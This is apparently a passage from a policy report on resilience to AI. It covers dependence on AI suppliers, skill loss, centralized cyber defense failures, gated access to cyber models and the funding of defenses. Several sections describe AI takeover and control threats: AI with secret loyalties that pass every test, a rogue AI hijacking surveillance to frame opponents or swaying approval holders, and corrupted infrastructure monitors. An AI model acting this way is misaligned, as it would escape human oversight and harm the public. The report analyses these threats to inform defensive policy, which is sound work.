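A city that can end its AI contract can insist on changes, but switching suppliers can be expensive. Suppose, as a made-up example, that switching would cost $30 million for new software, record transfers and training. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $10 million a year more than its rivals before switching would save the city money. The city could reduce this lock-in by requiring the supplier to keep records in a form that other suppliers can use.

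Several suppliers help less if they all fail together. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026. Switching AI suppliers also doesn't give people more say in the decisions. To give them more say, the city has to be able to run its housing office without AI, at least for a while.

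Gruetzemacher argues that fallbacks make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, but he applies this only to rogue AI, because circuit breakers don't need anyone's permission. The argument also seems to apply to AI that gains influence gradually, since a minister is unlikely to remove an AI system from the pensions office if pensions would stop the next day.

Kulveit and colleagues also discuss laws that require human oversight or stop AI from owning assets, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without one may grow richer. Jackson (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's success depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so well-prepared countries could outperform those that developed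 AI first. This argument should hold where failures are frequent and expensive, but AI might gain influence slowly without causing any accident that anyone records as a loss.

Records of who decided what can help people notice a loss of control and reverse it. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayments from welfare recipients. It didn't use modern AI, but it removed much of the checking that officials had done. It raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people. Court challenges helped end it, and a public inquiry later used internal documents to show that government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

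A record of who approved a decision is useful only if that person had a real chance to reject it. An official who approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has, on average, 72 seconds for each. When several organizations share a system, it may be unclear who can stop it. Eurasia Review's *Digital Failures Cross Borders, Who Has the Authority To Intervene?*, an opinion piece from November 2026, proposes that organizations agree by contract who may authorize a major change and who may reverse it.

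### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

Skills may start to disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) notes that this advice looks premature a decade later.

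RAND gives two older examples of skills lost for reasons other than AI. When unemployment soared in 2020, American states had to call programmers out of retirement because their benefits systems ran on COBOL, a language that few younger programmers had learned. Nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of some weapons materials couldn't reproduce a component from the 1970s and 1980s, and rebuilding that ability took substantial investment. The examples show that skills can disappear when nobody practices them, but not how quickly AI might cause this.

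Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived, but only 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, and the clinics were doing many more colonoscopies by then, so a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

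AI can also stop people from learning a skill. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Compared with students who practiced without it, those who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. New recruits at a power company could have the same problem if AI always gave them the answer.

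Older research on automation suggests that some skills last longer than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues reported that 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks that computers usually handle, such as keeping track of the plane's position. A water company that only drilled its staff in turning valves by hand might therefore miss the harder skill of knowing which valve to turn.

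RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, such as grid dispatchers and water-treatment operators, with funded training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures and regular drills. Such a reserve looks wasteful until an emergency, so RAND expects markets to provide too little of it. If 6% of the people who could run a plant by hand left each year (an invented figure) and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 11 years.

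A reserve would make it possible to turn AI off, but it wouldn't fully restore the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that needs its reservists only in emergencies depends on them much less than on people who do the work every day.

### Could AI-run defense increase dependence?

AI is already spreading into the systems that hardening protects. *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), says AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, uses of AI range from dashboards that analyze a plant's data to real-time management of demand and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions.

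Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI failures can be much more serious in infrastructure than in other sectors. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, but one at a utility could cut off power or water. AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so trouble in either could spread to the other. As AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course. They compare adopting AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which led to cyber threats that utilities still struggle with.

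They urge governments and companies to apply established resilience practices now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. Many businesses should still be able to do this. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI usually speeds up applications and is not yet a core part of how they work.

Security teams may find it especially hard to avoid depending on AI. Hugging Face relied on AI to analyze the July break-in quickly, and a team that faces many such attacks can't do everything by hand. But junior analysts learn partly by working through routine alerts. If AI handles all of them, there may be few experienced analysts in ten years, and nobody who can tell whether the AI is missing something or can safely be turned off.

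The danger is greatest for defenses that need AI all the time, such as AI monitoring systems. People can make and run an air filter without AI, even if AI helped design it. Software rewritten by AI falls somewhere in between. For example, Claude rewrote Bun too fast for anyone to read all the new code closely, so programmers may need AI to maintain it. Organizations could limit their dependence on AI by having analysts regularly work without it and by keeping simpler alarms on their most important systems.

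### When an emergency forces the choice

Hardening can still help against gradual loss of control by preventing a crisis that would speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who suggests that AI could gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control similarly.

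A less extreme crisis could also push people into depending on AI. Suppose a cyberattack closed a region's hospitals for a month, and an AI company offered to run admissions and prescriptions. Managers would probably accept, and might never hire back the staff who did that work. Emergency measures often outlast the emergency. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years, and a new law then made several of its powers permanent.

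A crisis is also a bad time to start relying on AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems struggle with cascading failures that their training didn't prepare them for. It recommends limiting how much AI can do alone in critical infrastructure, with the level of oversight based on the task's complexity, its risk and how severe a failure would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how much hardening might help. Suppose a country has a 3% chance each year of an emergency that leaves it permanently dependent on AI, which adds up to about 46% over 20 years. Suppose it also has a separate 40% chance of becoming just as dependent through ordinary contracts over the same period. The chance of at least one of these happening is about 67%. If hardening halved the yearly risk of an emergency, the total would fall to about 56%, which is a real gain but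 leaves most of the risk in place.

Hardening helps only if people can still do the work themselves. A hospital with working generators and offline records could refuse the AI company's offer only if some of its doctors could still read an X-ray without AI.

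## When does central defense become a target or a source of power?

Few hospitals could defend their computers without help, so most buy security from companies that protect thousands of organizations at once. This is usually cheaper and better than each hospital building its own defenses, but a mistake or a break-in at the security company can reach every customer. Whoever runs the defense, or can give orders to those who do, also gains power over the people it protects.

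### One update, millions of machines

Security software needs deep access to a computer because it has to watch every program and resist attempts to switch it off. An attacker who takes control of the software gets the same access. The software also updates itself constantly, and customers rarely check the updates. Network-management software creates a similar risk.

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company and hid their own code in Orion updates released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then chose targets among these customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own systems. The attack exposed the customers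 who had followed the usual advice to install updates promptly.

CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, accidentally caused the outage of July 19, 2024 when it sent Windows computers a small file meant to help its software recognize a new kind of attack. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software had only 20 and crashed looking for the last one. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

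CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft said was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

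Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two similar accidents in late 2025. On November 18, a file used to recognize bots doubled in size, and the program that read it crashed across the company's network. ChatGPT, X and many other sites were hard to reach for about three hours. On December 5, Cloudflare changed its filters to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For 25 minutes, the change broke sites that accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handled.

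AI could deepen this dependence. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes putting AI monitors inside the control systems of grids and utilities, where they would learn what normal operation looks like and react to anything else. He warns that the monitors would sit deep inside critical infrastructure and wants the government to protect them against tampering as strictly as any national security asset. An attacker who copied a monitor might learn a lot about how a plant runs, and one who corrupted it could train it to treat an attack as normal.

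### Why small towns still need shared defenses

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. A town with one or two water operators can't hire a security team. A shared center can monitor thousands of these towns and, when one is attacked, warn all the others within minutes. Only a central defender can protect customers who have not yet fixed a flaw themselves, as Cloudflare's change in December was meant to do.

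The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center already warns thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, and helps them with incidents. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot with the center that gives some of its members access to AI models, training and hands-on help. The training matters because a town that receives a list of 200 flaws may not know which to fix first.

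Towns and hospitals that share a security supplier can have fewer failures on average, but they risk all failing at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals run their own security and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. About 50 fail each year, nearly always at different times. If they all move to one good supplier, each hospital's chance of failing on its own drops to 1%, but there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a failure that hits all of them at once. The average falls from 50 failures a year to about 15.

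But a hospital without computers can usually send patients to a neighbor, unless the neighbor's computers are down too. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down at the same time. With separate defenses, outages then cause 50 units of harm a year. With a shared defense, they cause 5,010 on average, almost all of it from a disaster that happens about once in 200 years. Sharing therefore makes most sense where one failure doesn't make the next one worse, as with library websites, and needs the most care in hospitals and power grids.

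### What the defenders know

A central defender also learns where everyone is weak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying before telling Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya, which wiped Maersk's network, used the same tool in June.

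AI makes lists of unpatched software flaws longer. By late May 2026, Anthropic held details of well over a thousand flaws in open-source software that maintainers had apparently not yet patched. A government could steal such a list or demand it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the authorities within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later found that organizations with ties to Chinese intelligence could see the reports.

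Control over DNA screening gives similar power. Anyone who can see the orders knows which laboratories work on which pathogens, and whoever keeps the list of dangerous sequences can delay a rival's research by adding the sequences it uses.

### Who may use the strongest cyber models

AI companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic, for example, chose which organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the first, and the June expansion added organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organizations is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool,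 but it almost necessarily excludes a small town's water company.

Public agencies were not guaranteed access to Mythos. In April, CISA, the agency responsible for protecting American infrastructure, had no access while some other agencies did, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. CISA had access by June, but Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had not clearly told it how to use the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had to wait until June, after weeks of worry that Europe was falling behind, according to CPO Magazine. Meanwhile, members of a private Discord channel for finding unreleased models reportedly gained access without permission. One of them told Bloomberg, in an account reposted on longform.social, that the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

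OpenAI's program, Daybreak, is larger, with about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September. Individuals, companies and governments can apply, and OpenAI decides whom to admit based on their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others. A contract does not guarantee a place. The Blue tier covers ordinary defensive work such as analyzing malware. The Red tier covers testing systems by attacking them with permission, and only organizations can apply. Its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.

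The difference between the tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced techniques, such as linking several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, completed 95%. A hospital's security staff would rarely need these techniques, but an independent researcher might have to prove a flaw is exploitable before a company agrees to fix it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

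OpenAI was stricter still with GPT-6 Astra, which found and used two zero-days during testing. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company at first gave the full cyber features only to a small group that included the US government, and that it declined to name the other members. By late November, Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals. Daybreak's approved users also include defense and law enforcement organizations, some of which break into other people's systems as part of their work. OpenAI's rules limit them to authorized defensive work, but outsiders can't check whether these users comply.

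Governments can overrule the companies. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and its own employees. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It understood the concern to be a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said this method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

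Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. It traced the order to concerns from Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. Some approved organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. ENISA lost access because of an export rule, though the security needs of Europe's hospitals and power companies had not changed. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,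 2026).

Rich countries have had most of the early access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI said it had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. People elsewhere still benefit when Microsoft uses a restricted model to repair Windows, because the patch also reaches a clinic in Malawi. The clinic benefits much less if its records run on a program written by a local company, since nobody with access to the model has a reason to examine that program.

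Restrictions also become less useful as other models catch up. Once the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits in August, withholding Mythos Preview from a small defender did much less to keep that ability from criminals. Limits on the newest model can still delay misuse by a few months, but after that they mainly hold back people who follow the rules.

### The vulnerable world and the case for watching everyone

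Some people think that even the best defenses could not make society safe without much more central control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, nearly every ball has been white (beneficial) or gray (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

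That condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require every country to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change everyone's motives or halt technology, so he considers far stronger policing and global governance. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings and alert human officers when someone seems to be making a forbidden weapon. He roughly estimated that this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He doesn't propose building the system now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it. But he argues that in a vulnerable world,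 the danger would be a serious reason to accept it.

False alarms would be a problem even under an honest government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world are trying to build such a weapon, and the system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag 990 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people. Police would have to investigate everyone flagged quickly.

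The freedom tags also show why Vitalik Buterin worries about an AI hijacking central surveillance. An AI that controlled them would know where everyone was and who was organizing against it. It could hide its helpers and send the police after its opponents by making them look like terrorists. Without the tags, it would have to build such a system itself, and someone might notice.

Human hackers have already turned surveillance systems against the people who built them. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretapping features in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

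Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true. If anyone could destroy a city with kitchen supplies, air filters and patches would not help much, and surveillance might be the only protection left. But most dangers that defenders can name today require something scarcer. A government can check DNA orders, for example, without recording conversations in people's homes. A hijacked DNA screening system would also give an AI far less power than a hijacked network of eight billion cameras.

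### Could the defender seize power?

A person could also misuse central defenses, and AI might make that easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from others. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that protection.

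Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test but serves them at a critical moment. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI for planning, weapons and hacking.

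A national AI defender could provide all three. Suppose a government gave the defender administrator rights over the computers of every ministry, court and broadcaster so that it could repair them quickly. During a coup, its operators could lock judges out of their files and read the opposition's messages. Human administrators in each building might have refused, but the government would no longer employ them. A secret loyalty in such a system would be like the SolarWinds attack, but with a political aim. It might be even harder to find, because nobody can read a model's aims from its weights as a programmer can read code.

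This argument is theoretical. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, successful coups in rich, long-established democracies are very rare, and current models still can't replace an army. Access to cyber models is also much wider than in the scenario, since more than 2,000 organizations have some access. The worry is more realistic for unreleased models, which only a developer's staff, and perhaps a government, can use. Kokotajlo imagines the executives of one or two companies and a president ruling as a "junta" by making AI loyal to themselves.

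Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing strong capabilities among several institutions. Sharing makes misuse harder to prevent, because each additional user could leak or abuse the model. But sharing with courts, legislatures and rival agencies would add far fewer risky users than releasing the weights.

### Designs that spread control

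Releasing updates in stages is the cheapest improvement. CrowdStrike's faulty file went to all its Windows customers at once, and the company has since begun releasing such files to small groups first. If the supplier in the 1,000-hospital example tries every update on 10 hospitals first and catches nine out of ten faults that way, the average harm falls from 5,010 units a year to about 510. Splitting the hospitals between two independent suppliers would only cut it to about 2,500, because 500 hospitals could still fail together.

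But staged updates work much better against mistakes than against attackers. The code hidden in Orion lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, so a trial lasting a few days would have missed it. From June 2025, hackers who had broken into the hosting service for Notepad++, a popular text editor, redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers. Anyone else who tested the update received the genuine one. Staging also delays protection, which is dangerous when criminals are already exploiting the flaw the update fixes.

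Having several suppliers limits how far a hijacked update can spread and lets customers switch if one supplier abuses its position. This protects less than it seems to if the suppliers all rely on the same AI model or cloud company. Another precaution is to give security software less access. Since the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft has been working with security companies to run their products outside the kernel, so that a faulty one could crash without taking the whole computer down.

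Public code lets outsiders look for hidden functions, but the program that customers install may not match it. At SolarWinds, hackers swapped in their own code while the company's computers were turning the source code into a finished program, so the stored source looked clean. Reproducible builds address this by letting several independent groups build the program from the same code and check that the results are identical.

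Open code protects users only if someone examines it. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of a volunteer maintainer slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. If he hadn't, millions of servers could have been exposed.

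Split authority means that no one person or organization can act alone. A utility's computers could refuse any update that lacked signatures from both the supplier and an independent tester. The law could require a government to convince a court or an independent board before cutting off a model. While the case was pending, a board could order a short emergency suspension, which would lapse unless the government produced its evidence. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

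Splitting power among countries is harder. Kokotajlo wants international regulation of the most advanced AI, run by a body about as dominant as the UN Security Council, which he considers too weak to be dangerous. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that any of the council's five permanent members could veto such an arrangement. Limits that prevent a body from abusing its power can also prevent it from acting at all.

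Screening can also reveal less than it does now. SecureDNA, a free system for checking DNA orders, hides each order from the people who run the checks. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and turns each into a number, x. It raises x to a secret random power, r, and sends the result to several key holders. Together they raise it to a second secret power, k, though each knows only a share of k. The supplier's computer then undoes r, which leaves x<sup>k</sup>:

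x → x<sup>r</sup> → x<sup>rk</sup> → x<sup>k</sup>

It compares x<sup>k</sup> with a list of dangerous sequences processed the same way. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number, so nobody can feasibly work backwards. The key holders never see the order, and the supplier never sees a readable list of dangerous sequences. A dishonest supplier could submit guesses to learn what is on the list, so the key holders have to limit the number of checks. Cryptography also can't ensure that whoever decides what goes on the list does so fairly.

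### Which arrangement suits which danger?

| Arrangement | Misuse | Gradual loss of control | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central defender with full access | Best at protecting small organizations, until someone hijacks it | Worst, since nobody else keeps the skills to take over | Worst, since one successful break-in could turn every defense against people |
| Every organization on its own | Poor, since attackers can pick off the weakest | Best if people do the work, though few organizations can afford that | Mixed, with no single target but many easy ones |
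| Several suppliers with staged updates | Nearly as good as one defender, with some delay | Better, since customers can switch suppliers, but they still depend on one | Better if the suppliers use unrelated AI models |
| Shared service with split authority | Good, but slower in an emergency | Good if the key holders understand what they approve | Good unless the AI persuades or controls enough key holders |

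Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists should therefore accept more central control than someone who worries mainly about rogue AI. Split authority looks like the best compromise, but it depends on people taking the job seriously. If five officials must approve every update and all five ask the same AI whether the update is safe, the AI effectively makes the decision. This could happen gradually, without anyone attacking the system, as busy officials learn that the AI is usually right.

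Sharing information is also much less risky than sharing control. A national center can warn every town about a software flaw, write the patch and explain how to install it without being able to change anything on the towns' computers. Some towns would ignore the warning, and a few would suffer attacks that a central defender could have stopped. A reasonable division would let the center update office computers directly, in stages, but require someone at the plant to approve any change to the controllers that run pumps and breakers.

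## Who pays for these defenses, and could they weaken other safeguards?

The people who would benefit from a defense are rarely the ones who have to pay for it, so societies tend to build too few defenses. AI developers have promised large sums, but much of the money is for other purposes, and they have spent only a small part of it. Critics also worry that defenses could do harm, for example by giving these developers an excuse to take more risks.

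### Why defenses are underfunded

A school that installs good air filters pays the whole cost, but its pupils' grandparents and local hospital staff also catch fewer infections. If the filters help stop a pandemic, people on other continents benefit too. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe the same problem in medical research, where a valuable dataset may not get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for it.

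On a computer network, one company's break-in can spread to others. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after the September 11 attacks that a business might not protect itself if harm could still reach it through unprotected neighbors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 21 companies share a network. Each has a 10% chance a year of a break-in that costs it $10 million, and a break-in at one company has a 50% chance of spreading to each of the others. Protection costs $500,000 a year but doesn't stop attacks that arrive through another company on the network.

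If the other 20 companies buy protection, buying it saves the last one $1 million a year on average. If none of them do, the last company has a 64% chance of catching the problem from a partner even if it buys protection, so protection saves it only about $360,000. Every company would then be rational to go without, even though they would all be much better off if they all paid.

Success is also hard to see, because nobody can point to the outbreak that a filter prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

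### How much have funders promised, and how much have they spent?

The largest pledge is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI. The foundation announced it in October 2025 to fund both societal resilience and research into curing diseases. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* describes all of it as money for societal resilience. Zaremba, who leads the resilience program, confirms in a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI* that the money covers both purposes. He doesn't give the split and says only that the foundation will invest the money "in the years ahead". The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation had set no timetable.

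In June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. As of October 1, his essay was still the resilience program's latest news on the foundation's website. The foundation's disease program had announced $100 million in grants in April and more than $125 million in September. The resilience program also funds work on AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the $130 million will go to the defenses in this report.

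The foundation's spending is growing quickly from a low base. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those figures cover all its programs, but even if every approved grant counted toward the pledge, the total would be 4% of the amount pledged.

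The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company, made a separate $1 billion commitment in September to support the cybersecurity of essential services, starting in the United States. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* both describe the support as six months of subsidized access to OpenAI's tools. A water company could use it to search for software flaws but not to hire an electrician. The commitment probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, since the company sets the price of that access.

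Access to AI helps least where people are the bottleneck. In a program called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help open-source projects. Exame reports that by October 25, the program had recorded 1,995 possible flaws and written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466 of them.

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic mostly asks governments to pay. It wants them to fund engineers to work inside small utilities and hospitals, a reserve of industrial controllers that take a long time to replace, and enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. The framework commits none of Anthropic's own money. Separately, when it launched Project Glasswing in April, the company promised up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

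Government money is harder to add up because most of it is part of ordinary budgets for health, policing and utilities. These are some of the more relevant programs.

| Program | Money promised | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| US state and local cybersecurity grants | $1 billion over four years, under a 2021 law | Better security for state and local governments; about $172 million had gone out by August 2024 |
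| UK systemic AI safety grants | £8.5 million, announced in 2024 | Research on protecting society from AI risks |
| UK National Biosecurity Centre | £1 billion, announced in 2025 | Laboratories for dangerous animal diseases, which will take years to build |
| EU Cyber Solidarity Act | About €1.1 billion, roughly a third of it from member countries | Shared monitoring centers and a reserve of emergency responders |

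Only the smallest of these programs is specifically about AI. The others would still help against AI-enabled attacks, but their budgets don't reflect any judgment about how much AI has raised the danger.

### Do societies prepare before a disaster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting in July 2025 on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, argued that societies often fail to build defenses even after a disaster. He wrote that Covid-19 led neither to massive investment in fast defenses nor to the end of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

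The American record mostly supports him. The government used up much of its respirator stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced it when Covid arrived. In September 2021, the White House proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparation over seven to ten years, but Congress funded only a small part of it. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines.

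He is only partly right about gain-of-function research. Two months before his comment, a presidential order had paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it did little to restrict privately funded research.

In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to Covid, killed 38 people in South Korea and showed how slowly the country could test for a new infection. The government then changed the rules so officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In February 2020, South Korea was testing thousands of people a day for Covid while American laboratories were struggling with a faulty test.

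The repair of software before the year 2000 is a good example of preparing before any disaster. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Critics concluded that much of the money was wasted, because countries such as Italy had spent far less and also had few problems. But those countries may have relied less on computers or benefited from software that others had fixed. One date error that was missed, at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, led to wrong assessments of Down syndrome risk for more than 150 pregnant women. Some of the spending was probably excessive, but it is unclear how much.

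The year 2000 problem was unusually easy to prepare for because everyone knew the date, programmers knew what to look for, and a bank that ignored the problem would have damaged its own business. Companies hardening their software against AI don't know when an attack will come or exactly what to look for, and a company that neglects this work bears only part of the harm, since an intruder often hurts its customers more. Nobody knows when an engineered pandemic might start or which pathogen to look for, and ignoring the risk doesn't damage a company's own business in the same way.

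Zaremba uses fire and electricity to argue that societies can make powerful technologies safe. Both examples also support Yudkowsky's point about timing, because fire departments and electrical codes came after cities had burned and people had been electrocuted. Societies can learn from accidents when the first ones are small enough to survive. Even then they can forget the lessons, so Anthropic wants binding public reviews after every major biological incident, with deadlines for acting on them.

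### Can preparing pay for itself?

In a July 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson gives governments a selfish reason to pay for these defenses. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents a normal part of life, so he measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus its losses.

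He illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but loses 5% less to accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and that accidents cost the leader $90 billion. The leader keeps $10 billion a year. The follower starts three years later but keeps $14.5 billion a year, so its total catches up just under seven years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader $102 billion, the leader loses $2 billion a year while the follower gains $3.1 billion.

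But if accidents cost the leader only $10 billion, the follower would need 540 years to catch up. The argument therefore depends on accidents consuming most of AI's benefits, which Jackson presents as one of several possible futures. He also sets aside extreme cases such as human extinction, where national advantage would mean little. Some of his proposals, such as capping the number of orders an AI agent can place in an hour, are cheap enough to make sense in almost any future.

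He finds that national AI strategies overlook resilience as a source of advantage. The American and Chinese strategies include measures against AI risk, and the European Union puts more weight on safety, but none of them presents these efforts as a way to compete.

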